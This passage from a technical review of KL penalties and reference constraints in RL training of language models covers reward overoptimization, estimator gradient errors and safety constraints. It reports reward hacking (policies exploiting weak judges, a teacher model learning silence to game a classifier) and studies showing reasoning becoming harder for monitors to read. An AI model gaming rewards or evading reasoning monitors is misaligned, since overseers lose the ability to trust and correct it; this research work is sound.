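Later experiments mostly agree. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a weaker judge model and evaluated it with a stronger one. The policies exploited the weaker judge in similar ways at every penalty weight tested (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning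 from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from steering training towards regions where small parameter changes have little effect on the reward. The reward model tends to be more accurate in these regions.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the useful KL budget depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a share p of all responses relevant, and the developer has M comparisons. They prove that with a KL budget of K,

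gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K comes from an inequality that bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ minimizes this bound at σ√(2K). The same argument applied to the negative of the reward shows that the true reward can't fall by more than σ√(2K) either. The limit from the data grows slowly, so doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful budget by at most 0.69 nats.

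Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M itself. These results support very slow growth but barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and didn't train a policy. Their theory explains why gains stop but not why the gold score falls, because their proof assumes the proxy is the best possible estimate from the data.

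*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge". KL control limits how far the policy can follow a flawed reward but does not correct the reward.

### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as true quality plus an error. If the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, even a tiny KL divergence can allow an enormous gain in this flawed reward.

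Suppose the chance that a response from the copy has a reward above t is 1/t³. Now raise the total probability of those responses to 10/t and scale down the rest slightly. The average reward rises by about 15 for each of these values of t:

| t | Chance above t, copy | Chance above t, policy | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 |
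| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |

As the rewards get more extreme, the policy can produce them less often, and the total divergence shrinks towards zero. If the chance of a reward exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, the policy in the first row would have a divergence of 9.9 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as you like. If true quality is light-tailed, its average barely changes at such a small divergence. The policy then scores extremely well while being hardly better than the reference policy, so training has achieved nothing useful. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

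A heavy-tailed reward also leaves the KL-penalised objective with no optimal policy, because Z(x), the copy's average of exp(r/β), is infinite. A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are bounded, but Kwa and colleagues argue that the result still matters when the rewards look heavy-tailed over the range the model can reach. The problem does not arise when an answer checker gives a reward of 0 or 1.

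They also prove that if quality and error are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then the true quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence is a strong assumption, and they show that it isn't enough to assume only that the error averages zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, the error can be large only for mediocre responses. Selecting for very high reward then picks mediocre responses whose errors happen to raise their reward, and average quality ends up no better than at the start.

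Two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed in tests. Both scored 30,000 random token sequences, and the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, also scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. Only Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The best sequence found in a search for unusually high Starling scores was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

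However, Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, which errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality should not cause. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, so the features that inflate the reward also make a response worse. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. They acknowledge that training may never find their extreme policies, because these are only one family among many with high reward.

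*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds that the tail of the gap between measure and goal determines how harmful optimisation becomes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), however, drops the assumption that error and quality are independent, and analyses a case in which performance on the true goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. The dependence between error and quality can therefore matter as much as the tail.

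Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily. The version of order 2 is

log of the average of (π / π_ref)² over the copy's responses

The Rényi divergence grows as the rewards become more extreme, from 11.5 to 13.8 to 18.4 nats for the three policies in the table above. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. In their experiments, both with deliberately heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties restrained extreme rewards and kept proxy and gold scores in closer agreement than a KL penalty did.

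### Copies that imitate people

The last of these limits is that a language model trained on human text only imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the model doesn't guarantee staying close to how people behave.

Suppose a trusted person would never take some action, but an imitator that otherwise matches them gives it a 1% chance because its data can't rule it out. The KL divergence of the person's behaviour from the imitator's is about 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes an action the person never would. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so a policy can be far from the person even when both are close to the imitator.

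The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives some weight to every computable explanation of its data and more weight to simpler ones. One explanation is that people behave normally until some new event happens and then do whatever maximises the reward. If the event has never happened, this fits the data exactly as well as the explanation that people always behave normally, so its relative weight depends on how many extra bits it takes to describe. With 20 extra bits, the relative weight is about one in a million, so a policy could switch to maximising reward with a KL divergence of about 14 nats from the imitator.

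More data helps very little. The amount of data affects the bound only indirectly, by making the remaining new events harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They acknowledge that no real model works like this ideal imitator.

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher's reward was how positive a classifier rated the student's replies. They imposed a hard KL budget of 10 or 20 nats on the whole conversation, because a fixed penalty had either overwhelmed the reward or been too weak to matter. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With 20 nats the teacher learned to say nothing, and with 10 it moved partway towards silence. The teacher used most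 of its budget in the first few turns, after which staying silent added almost no KL divergence. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the untrained teacher above the 20-nat one 88.7% of the time and above the 10-nat one 84.7% of the time.

In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat teacher was silent even more often. A low average divergence per token can therefore be misleading, so Cohen and colleagues recommend watching the total.

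A KL budget of 10 nats lets training make a behaviour certain if the reference copy shows it once in about 22,000 responses. A developer could test the copy thoroughly and still miss such a behaviour, because a test with 4,000 responses would have only about a 17% chance of showing it even once.

Limiting total variation, the largest change in any event's probability, to one percentage point would keep average accuracy from changing by more than one point. But Cohen and colleagues show that such a limit is worse than a KL limit at preventing rare disasters, because the only actions it makes more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward. It also allows actions that the copy would never take, which a finite KL budget rules out.

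Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which considers several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true model is among them, any policy that stays within a given KL divergence from this imitator also stays within that divergence from the person. The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. Cohen and colleagues prove that these requests become rare over time, but they don't know how to build a practical version.

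## How KL penalties are used, reset and dropped in current training

The guarantee from a KL penalty depends on training that maximises reward minus β times the true divergence from the frozen copy. Common training software maximises something slightly different, because it estimates the divergence from sampled tokens and often computes the wrong gradient from the estimate. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty and limit the size of each update instead.

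### Putting the penalty in the reward or the loss

A language model has too many possible responses for training software to compute the KL divergence exactly. The software instead calculates an estimate, k, from the probabilities that the policy and the reference copy give to each token of a rollout.

The software can subtract the penalty, β · k, from the reward. The optimiser then treats the penalty as a fixed number and makes heavily penalised responses less likely. Lambert describes PPO as subtracting each token's penalty from that token's reward, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a simpler algorithm that compares each response with the others to the same prompt, as subtracting the total for the whole response. GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss, the quantity that the optimiser minimises, and differentiates k directly.

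Each placement supplies only part of the gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, give the full expression:

∇KL = average of [∇k + k · ∇log π(y | x)]

Changing the policy's parameters changes both the KL estimate k for a given response, which gives the ∇k term, and how often the policy produces that response, which gives the k · ∇log π term. Software that puts k in the loss computes only the first term, and software that puts k in the reward computes only the second.

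### k1, k2 and k3

Let ρ be the copy's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's. The three common estimators are:

- k1 = −log ρ
- k2 = ½ (log ρ)²
- k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B. The copy gives each a probability of 50%, while the policy now gives A 80% and B 20%. The true divergence is 0.193 nats. Its gradient with respect to A's log-odds is positive (0.222), so a correct penalty pushes A's probability back down.

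| | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Gradient in the loss | Gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.222 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 |

k1 and k3 both have the right average, because the extra ρ − 1 in k3 averages to zero. k3 is never negative, and here its standard deviation is about a third of k1's, which makes it attractive for reporting the divergence. GRPO uses it in the loss.

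Tang and Munos warned in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) that a good estimate of the divergence can still have a bad gradient. When k1 is used in the loss, its average gradient is zero, so the penalty only adds noise. k2 gives the right gradient in the loss, even though its value is wrong. When k3 is used in the reward, its gradient has the wrong sign, so the penalty would push the policy further from the copy. For both k1 and k3, the two gradient columns add up to the correct 0.222, consistent with the full expression.

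*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical review, recommends putting k1 in the reward and treats this as equivalent to k2 in the loss. The two are equivalent for a single token, but in a longer response an early token also affects how far later ones diverge, which a token-by-token k2 loss omits.

### The direction of the divergence

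The 0.300 in the table is the correct gradient of the forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), but GRPO's formula contains the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that using k3 in the loss produces the forward divergence's gradient.

The reverse divergence averages over the policy's responses, so it mainly penalises new behaviour that the copy would rarely show. The forward divergence averages over the copy's responses, so it mainly penalises losing old behaviour. For example, the copy might solve a problem by algebra half the time and by geometry the other half. If the policy cuts geometry to 1%, the reverse divergence is 0.64 nats and the forward divergence is 1.61 nats. If the policy drops geometry completely, the reverse divergence rises only to 0.69 nats, while the forward divergence becomes infinite.

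GRPO's accidental use of the forward KL direction might therefore help preserve old abilities. But GRPO applies the penalty token by token to text that the policy has written, so if the policy no longer starts a particular response, the penalty doesn't cover the rest of it.

### What the gradient errors do in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, putting either the k1 or the k3 estimator of KL divergence in the reward or the loss. They used four values of the KL coefficient β, from 0.05 to 1. Every run with k3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely, and several runs with k1 in the loss became unstable.

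Both remaining combinations trained stably, and k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, it raised Qwen's scores by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college-level physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. Some of the difference may come from the strength of each penalty, because the same β restrains the policy by different amounts in the two places, and a larger β lowered scores.

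k3 can also produce extreme gradients. If the copy gives a token a probability of 50% and the policy gives it 0.1%, ρ is 500, and the gradient for that token is multiplied by about 500 whenever the policy happens to sample it. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports gradient spikes with k3 and smooth training with k2. Those experiments used diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at a time instead of writing strictly from left to right.

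### The weight missing from GRPO

After the first optimiser step on a batch, the rollouts come from the slightly older policy π_old, so GRPO multiplies the reward term for each token by the ratio

w = π_θ / π_old

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO leaves the weight w off the KL term. They correct this by averaging w · k3 instead of k3.

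In the two-token example, suppose the batch came from an older policy that gave A a probability of 70%. The batch then contains too many Bs, which have the larger penalty. GRPO's KL term averages 0.242 instead of 0.193, and its gradient is 0.41 instead of 0.222. Multiplying by w restores the correct average. It also corrects the gradient, because the optimiser now differentiates w along with k3:

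∇(w · k3) = w · (k3 + 1 − ρ) · ∇log π = w · k1 · ∇log π

The result is the gradient of the reverse divergence. The correction therefore matters even on the first step, when w equals 1 but still has a gradient.

Zhang and colleagues built a family of algorithms called RPG (regularized policy gradient) around this correction. They trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps and compared final accuracy with that of GRPO and DAPO, a popular successor to GRPO:

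| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.6% | 29.0% |
| DAPO | 40.6% | 35.1% |
| RPG, reverse KL | 39.9% | 34.4% |
| RPG, reverse KL, REINFORCE-style loss | 44.6% | 41.3% |

The advertised gain of up to six points over DAPO is the difference on AIME 2025 for the last row. The version in the row above also has a correctly weighted KL term but scored slightly below DAPO, so most of the gain probably comes from the REINFORCE-style loss and its clipping. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of the missing weight.

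### Choosing β

The first project to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models didn't fix β. As Lambert explains, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence in 2019 and let a controller adjust β to reach it:

e = (KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2
β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

β can change by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. This is close to a KL budget with an adjustable multiplier. Runs with different random seeds end at about the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare.

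Most developers later returned to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty. The open-source library Open Instruct uses a fixed 0.05 in the loss, while Shah and colleagues used 0.005 in some of their experiments. These values are hard to transfer between systems because their effect depends on the scale of the rewards and on whether the software sums or averages the penalty over tokens.

### Who still uses the penalty

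Early systems needed the KL penalty because their reward models had learned from the reference model's outputs and became unreliable on very different text. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K1.5 kept the penalty. DAPO then removed it in 2025, and other developers gradually did the same because they found that it limited performance. ProRL, a project on very long training runs, however, found that the penalty helps to balance exploring new solutions against exploiting known ones.

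Developers of the open-weight models that Lambert surveys have mostly dropped the KL penalty. GLM-5's developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". The recipes for Kimi K2 through Kimi K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. Lambert's own group tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set its coefficient, β, to zero.

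Lambert gives two reasons for the change. First, a program that checks answers is much harder to exploit than a reward model, so developers have less need to keep the policy near text like the reward model's training data. Second, agents that take many turns fail in a different way, because the policy in training drifts from the version that generated its rollouts, partly because large systems generate and train at the same time. In TMax, instability grew once tasks ran past ten turns and was absent below five. Training for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 therefore ignores updates on tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two versions.

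The KL penalty can also help keep training stable when rollouts come from out-of-date policies. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a number puzzle using rollouts from policies up to 20 updates old. Runs without a penalty became unstable, while runs with the k1 KL estimator in the reward or the k3 estimator in the loss did not.

A developer who wants shorter reasoning without lower accuracy loses little protection by removing the KL penalty, because a KL budget loose enough to permit much shorter answers guarantees almost nothing about accuracy. A separate accuracy constraint still works without the penalty. Developers can also track the KL divergence without penalising it. Lambert shows such a run with OLMo-2-7B and notes that a very large divergence usually means a bug or a broken model.

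### Moving the reference

Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the frozen reference policy with a copy of the current policy. Zhang and colleagues do this in RPG after a set number of optimiser steps, or when a moving average of the divergence per token exceeds a target. The policy can then move far from its starting point, although the penalty still discourages sudden changes. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can recover the performance lost to a KL penalty when training on out-of-date rollouts.

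RPG also uses less memory because its reference is the policy that generated the rollouts. The software can store the probabilities that policy assigned at the time, so only the current policy has to stay in the processors' memory during an update.

But each reset sets the divergence back to zero, and the penalty no longer counts the distance already covered. If every phase between resets reaches its optimum, each one multiplies the probability of a response by exp(r/β) before rescaling. After n phases, the policy is

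π_n(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(n · r(x, y) / β)

A single run with a penalty weight of β/n would produce exactly the same result. In the earlier example of a reward that favours a short, wrong answer, the first phase at β = 10 lowers accuracy from 85% to 83.7%. Accuracy falls to 67.6% after ten phases and 0.03% after a hundred, even though the policy changes little in each phase.

Real training phases usually end before reaching the optimum, so the decline would be slower. A developer can also reset the copy used for the KL penalty while keeping the original for accuracy comparisons.

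### KL divergence and forgetting

One argument for the penalty is that staying close to the starting model should preserve abilities that the new task doesn't use. The main evidence Lambert presents is Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal's *RL's Razor*, which found that a model's loss of earlier abilities closely followed its forward KL divergence from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task. In one set of results, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. A developer could therefore get an early warning of forgetting without testing every old ability.

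They also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning at the same performance on the new task, because it learns from the model's own responses. Suppose the starting model solves a task by one method 10% of the time, by another 0.1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Reinforcing its successes mostly reinforces the common method. A policy that always succeeds and keeps the two methods in their original proportions is 2.3 nats from the starting model. If the supervised examples all use the rare method, a model that copies them perfectly is 6.9 nats away.

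Training on the model's own responses accounted for the whole difference, so reinforcement learning keeps some of this protection even with β = 0. Lambert also cites a visual navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues that trained models on absolute directions such as "north" and tested them on relative ones such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy with relative directions from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

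These results don't show that a KL penalty prevents forgetting. Divergence and forgetting can be correlated because both grow as training continues. The usual penalty also limits the reverse divergence, whereas the forward divergence predicted forgetting. And the penalty covers only the training prompts, so a policy trained on mathematics could match the reference policy on every mathematics prompt and still answer medical questions differently. Because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer, a penalty on one may also limit changes in the other, but it is hard to predict by how much.

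OpenAI used a KL penalty when training InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, but the model's scores on public language tests still fell. The developers added a term that rewards the model for predicting ordinary text from its original training data. Minimising prediction error on a data set is the same as minimising the forward divergence from it, so the term protects behaviour on text that the reinforcement learning prompts don't cover.

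### Correcting the policy's answers: the online refiner

Ma and colleagues think a fixed KL penalty holds the policy back even when its answers are good. They instead give the frozen copy a prompt and the policy's response, and instruct it to repeat a good response word for word or make the smallest correction that fixes a bad one. Training then makes the corrected response more likely, but only if it earns a higher reward than the original. If the copy changes nothing, the rewards are equal and the copy has no effect on the policy.

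In one programming example, the policy's code ran but failed its tests because of an indexing error and earned −0.3. The copy fixed the condition, and the new version earned the full reward of 1. During training, the share of responses that the copy could improve fell below 10%.

Ma and colleagues compared this method with a KL penalty and with no constraint, using PPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on conversation and on programming. The reward rose and then collapsed without a constraint, levelled off with a KL penalty, and kept rising with the refiner. The researchers had raised the learning rate until training with a KL penalty began to collapse, then adjusted the penalty to restore stability, so the results show how the methods behave under unusually aggressive training.

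They also added the refiner to DAPO and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct to write programs:

| | Average over four Python tests | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.2% | – |
| DAPO | 29.3% | 17.8 hours |
| DAPO with refiner | 33.0% | 26.3 hours |

The headline gain of 30.8% is relative to the untrained model. Compared with DAPO, the refiner added 3.7 percentage points and took 48% longer. The settings list a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the DAPO runs, but the original method has no KL penalty, so the baseline may have been weaker than standard DAPO.

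The refiner also gives the policy extra examples of better answers, which could raise scores without restraining the policy. Because corrections count only if they raise the training reward, the method can't protect a quality that the reward leaves out. If the reward favours brevity, a correction that fixes a short, wrong answer by lengthening it counts only when the correctness bonus exceeds the length penalty. All four tests in the comparison with DAPO measured programming, so they don't show whether the model lost other abilities.

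### Limiting each step: DPPO

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that PPO's clipping measures the size of each update badly because it uses the ratio between new and old probabilities. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips the update, although the probability has changed by less than one percentage point. If another token's probability falls from 99% to 80%, the ratio is 0.81, within the usual interval of 0.8 to 1.2, so PPO does not clip the update, although the probability has changed by 19 points.

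Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) measures the absolute change in a token's probability. Its simplest version ignores an update to a sampled token if the token's probability has already changed by more than a threshold, usually 15 or 20 percentage points, and the update would move it further. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

DPPO measures change from the probabilities that the generating software used. These can differ from the training software's probabilities even when both run the same parameters, because of rounding and small differences in implementation. To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close. Methods without a limit collapsed as the gap between the two sets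 of probabilities grew, and so did a version of DPPO that measured change from probabilities recomputed by the training software.

The instability came from at most 0.5% of updates, those that cut the probability of a token in a poorly rewarded response by more than 50 percentage points. Blocking only these updates kept training stable, but raising the cut-off to 80 points led to collapse again. In five larger experiments, mostly with Qwen3-30B-A3B, DPPO learned faster than a version of GRPO and scored higher on AIME problems.

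Qi and colleagues also prove bounds on how much performance an update can lose, but these are too loose to guarantee anything at the thresholds they use. For rewards between 0 and 1, one version subtracts four times the total variation, summed over all tokens, from the expected gain. In a 1,000-token response, an average total variation of 0.00025 per token makes the subtracted amount 1, which is the largest possible loss. DPPO's threshold for a single token is at least 600 times that average. Most tokens move far less than the threshold, but DPPO doesn't limit the total variation summed across tokens.

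Like PPO's clipping, DPPO limits how much the policy can change per batch but not how much it can change in total. DPPO is much more permissive than PPO for rare tokens, since a token with a probability of 0.01% could in principle reach 15% in a single batch. The small learning rates used in practice make such jumps unlikely, but they don't prevent slow drift in one direction.

Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct against a reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2. By step 150, DPPO had raised the length-corrected win rate from 59.4% to 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO. The reward model's score then rose from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, but the win rate fell. They attribute this to reward hacking and report the model from step 150.

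## When the baseline is a poor standard

A relative constraint takes the frozen copy as its standard, however good or bad the copy is. If the copy often gives harmful answers, a policy that gives them just as often satisfies the constraint even when the tolerance is zero.

### Inherited faults

The safety training that Entesari and Fazlyab used to prepare their references made harmful responses less common in Qwen-3.5-4B. In two larger models, it made them more common:

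| Harmful responses | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Reference, after safety training | 78.6% | 54.6% |
| Chance constraint | 77.6–79.4% | 53.6–54.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 89.4–91.5% | 67.0–68.1% |

The ranges cover three fine-tuning tasks. The constraint worked as intended, keeping both models within about a point of their references, while plain fine-tuning made them much worse. But the constrained Llama model still gave harmful responses to more than three quarters of the 700 test prompts, at least 22 points more than before the safety training.

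The safety training may have damaged the models. Its learning rate was 50 times that of the later fine-tuning, and it cut Llama's accuracy on film reviews from 99.5% to 83.0%.

Using the original Llama model as the reference would probably not have exposed the problem. Safety training raised the log-probability of the stored safe responses, which is what the constraint measures, so the safety-trained model would almost certainly pass a comparison with the original even though its own responses had become far more harmful. A developer therefore needs to test a candidate reference on the behaviour that matters before freezing it.

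A relative constraint at least allows the policy to improve on a bad reference, whereas a KL penalty discourages that improvement. To cut harmful responses from 78.6% to 5%, a policy must move at least 1.3 nats from the reference. This bound follows from the same grouping argument that limits how much accuracy a KL budget can protect.

### How tolerances add up

A good reference can also lead to a poor model if developers keep replacing it. Suppose each accepted model becomes the reference for the next round of training, with the same tolerance ε. After n rounds, the only guarantee is

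Acc(π_n) ≥ Acc(π_0) − n · ε

With a tolerance of one percentage point per round, eight rounds can lower the score from 85% to 77% without any round breaking its limit. This can happen in practice when the goal is brevity, because training tends to keep shortening responses until it reaches the limit.

The total loss is much easier to detect than the individual losses. In the earlier example with 128 prompts and 16 rollouts, the standard error was 0.86 points. A one-point loss is barely larger than that, while an eight-point loss is more than nine times the standard error. Occasionally comparing the current model with the first one would reveal the decline even if the standard error had doubled by then.

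Developers can choose other standards. Suppose a model starts at 85%, the first round raises it to 90%, and every later round shortens responses and loses as many points as the rule allows. The tolerance is one point and the fixed floor is 80%.

| Standard | Accuracy after 8 rounds | After 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 83% | 75% |
| First model | 84% | 84% |
| Best model so far | 89% | 89% |
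| Fixed floor only | 80% | 80% |
| Latest model and fixed floor | 83% | 80% |

Keeping the first model as the baseline stops the decline but lets later training undo the five-point gain. The developer must also store the model itself, not just its scores, so that it can be run on new test prompts.

Using the best model so far as the baseline protects the gain, but noise can set the baseline too high. If eight models are equally good and each is scored on a separate batch with a standard error of 2.1 points, the highest score will be about three points above their true score on average. A one-point tolerance then puts the floor about two points above that true score. Rescoring the top model on fresh prompts removes this bias.

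"Best so far" is also ambiguous when there are several tests. Suppose one model scores 90% on mathematics and 70% on code, and another scores 80% and 85%. If the developer takes the best score on each test and allows a one-point drop, the floors are 89% and 84%, and neither model passes. A standard assembled from several models may therefore be impossible to meet, whereas a single reference policy always satisfies its own limits.

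### What an accuracy check misses

Even a good reference protects only what the developer measures, on the prompts the developer uses. Luc Feron and a co-author (2026), in *side effects of length penalty in rl*, looked for changes that an accuracy check would miss. They trained Qwen3-4B on 2,400 mathematics problems with the reward

correct · (1 − α · σ(z))

where z is the response's length relative to other correct responses to the same problem. With α = 0.4, every correct answer earns at least 0.6 and every wrong one earns nothing, so a short wrong answer never pays. This protects accuracy through the reward, without a reference constraint.

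Accuracy on AIME 2025 did not fall noticeably, but the model had only one attempt at each of the 30 problems per checkpoint. That gives a standard error of about nine points, so this check could have missed a sizeable drop.

The shortened model took shortcuts on other tasks. In one, the models had to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained only one. The original model checked every word and answered correctly 94% of the time. The shortened model was correct 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had judged whole paragraphs at a time and found no mistakes. Each model made 100 attempts, so the difference is probably not due to chance, but it could be. When asked to work step by step, the shortened model went back to checking every word.

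In two programming tasks, the shortened model made the important changes but often stopped before copying the rest of the code. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part also needed changing, the model included that part. But another model that read its reasoning could not detect the omissions.

Developers increasingly rely on models' written reasoning to notice misbehaviour. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can identify what a model is doing, for example from its reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) lists length penalties among several reasons to expect monitorability to decline, but the measurements so far disagree.

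Feron and a co-author gave their models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. When the hint changed the answer, they counted the reasoning as faithful if it said that the answer depended on the hint. The more training shortened the responses, the more often the reasoning was faithful. The model with the shortest responses used about 15% of the original number of tokens. Short responses were already more faithful before training, but this left about 59% of the increase unexplained for the most heavily penalised version of Qwen3-4B.

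The earlier paper *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* reported that length penalties make reasoning less faithful. Its keyword search, which used terms such as "Stanford" and "professor", counted reasoning that mentioned the hint and then dismissed it. When Feron and the co-author applied their own definition to that paper's models, faithfulness rose with the penalty. The result therefore depends heavily on the definition. It also depends on where the hint appears in the prompt.

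Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests in general also confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. In some models, more than half of the reasoning flagged as unfaithful was faithful by other measures.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, studied three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through compression. Further training that rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's own output improved monitorability in all three. Compression can therefore make reasoning harder to monitor, though some of this harm is reversible.

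Longer reasoning isn't always easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that raising the length limit in reinforcement learning can reduce the gains in monitorability even when it improves performance. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning* (2026), training for faithfulness also raised accuracy and was associated with shorter, more direct reasoning. Because accuracy and monitorability don't always improve together, a limit on one is a poor substitute for a limit on the other.

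A developer could instead give monitorability its own relative constraint by running the same tests on the policy and the copy, but the choice of copy would matter here too. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ often mix nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. A policy that only has to be as readable as R1 could be very hard to read. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, which suggests that monitors may become less reliable.

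### Requirements that don't depend on the old model

Some requirements should not depend on the baseline model. Dangerous advice is just as harmful if the baseline would have given it too. A maximum rate of harmful output is therefore a natural absolute threshold, as is the minimum accuracy a product needs to be useful.

A rate is also easier to interpret than a reward model's score, whose zero may be arbitrary, but it still needs a definition. Entesari and Fazlyab count a response as harmful when a classifier gives it a harm probability above 0.4, and a different cut-off would produce different rates from the same responses. A cap of 1% should therefore specify the classifier, the cut-off and the kind of prompts it covers.

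A developer can test such a cap without a reference policy. If they test 700 randomly chosen prompts and find at most two harmful responses, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. This holds only for prompts like those in the test, and only if the classifier labels the responses correctly.

The weakness of a cap is that it lets a model already below it get worse. If the current model gives harmful responses to 0.1% of prompts, a cap of 1% allows the next model to give them ten times as often.

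### Combining a floor with a reference

A combined rule avoids much of this slack:

Acc(π) ≥ max(F, Acc(π_ref) − ε)

The policy must score at least F, the fixed floor, and no more than ε below the reference. Suppose F is 80% and ε is one percentage point. If the reference scores 90%, the policy must reach 89%, which preserves most of the reference's performance, and the floor has no effect. If the reference scores 75%, the floor applies and the policy must improve to 80%.

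For harmful output, the inequality is reversed:

harm rate ≤ min(cap, reference's harm rate + ε)

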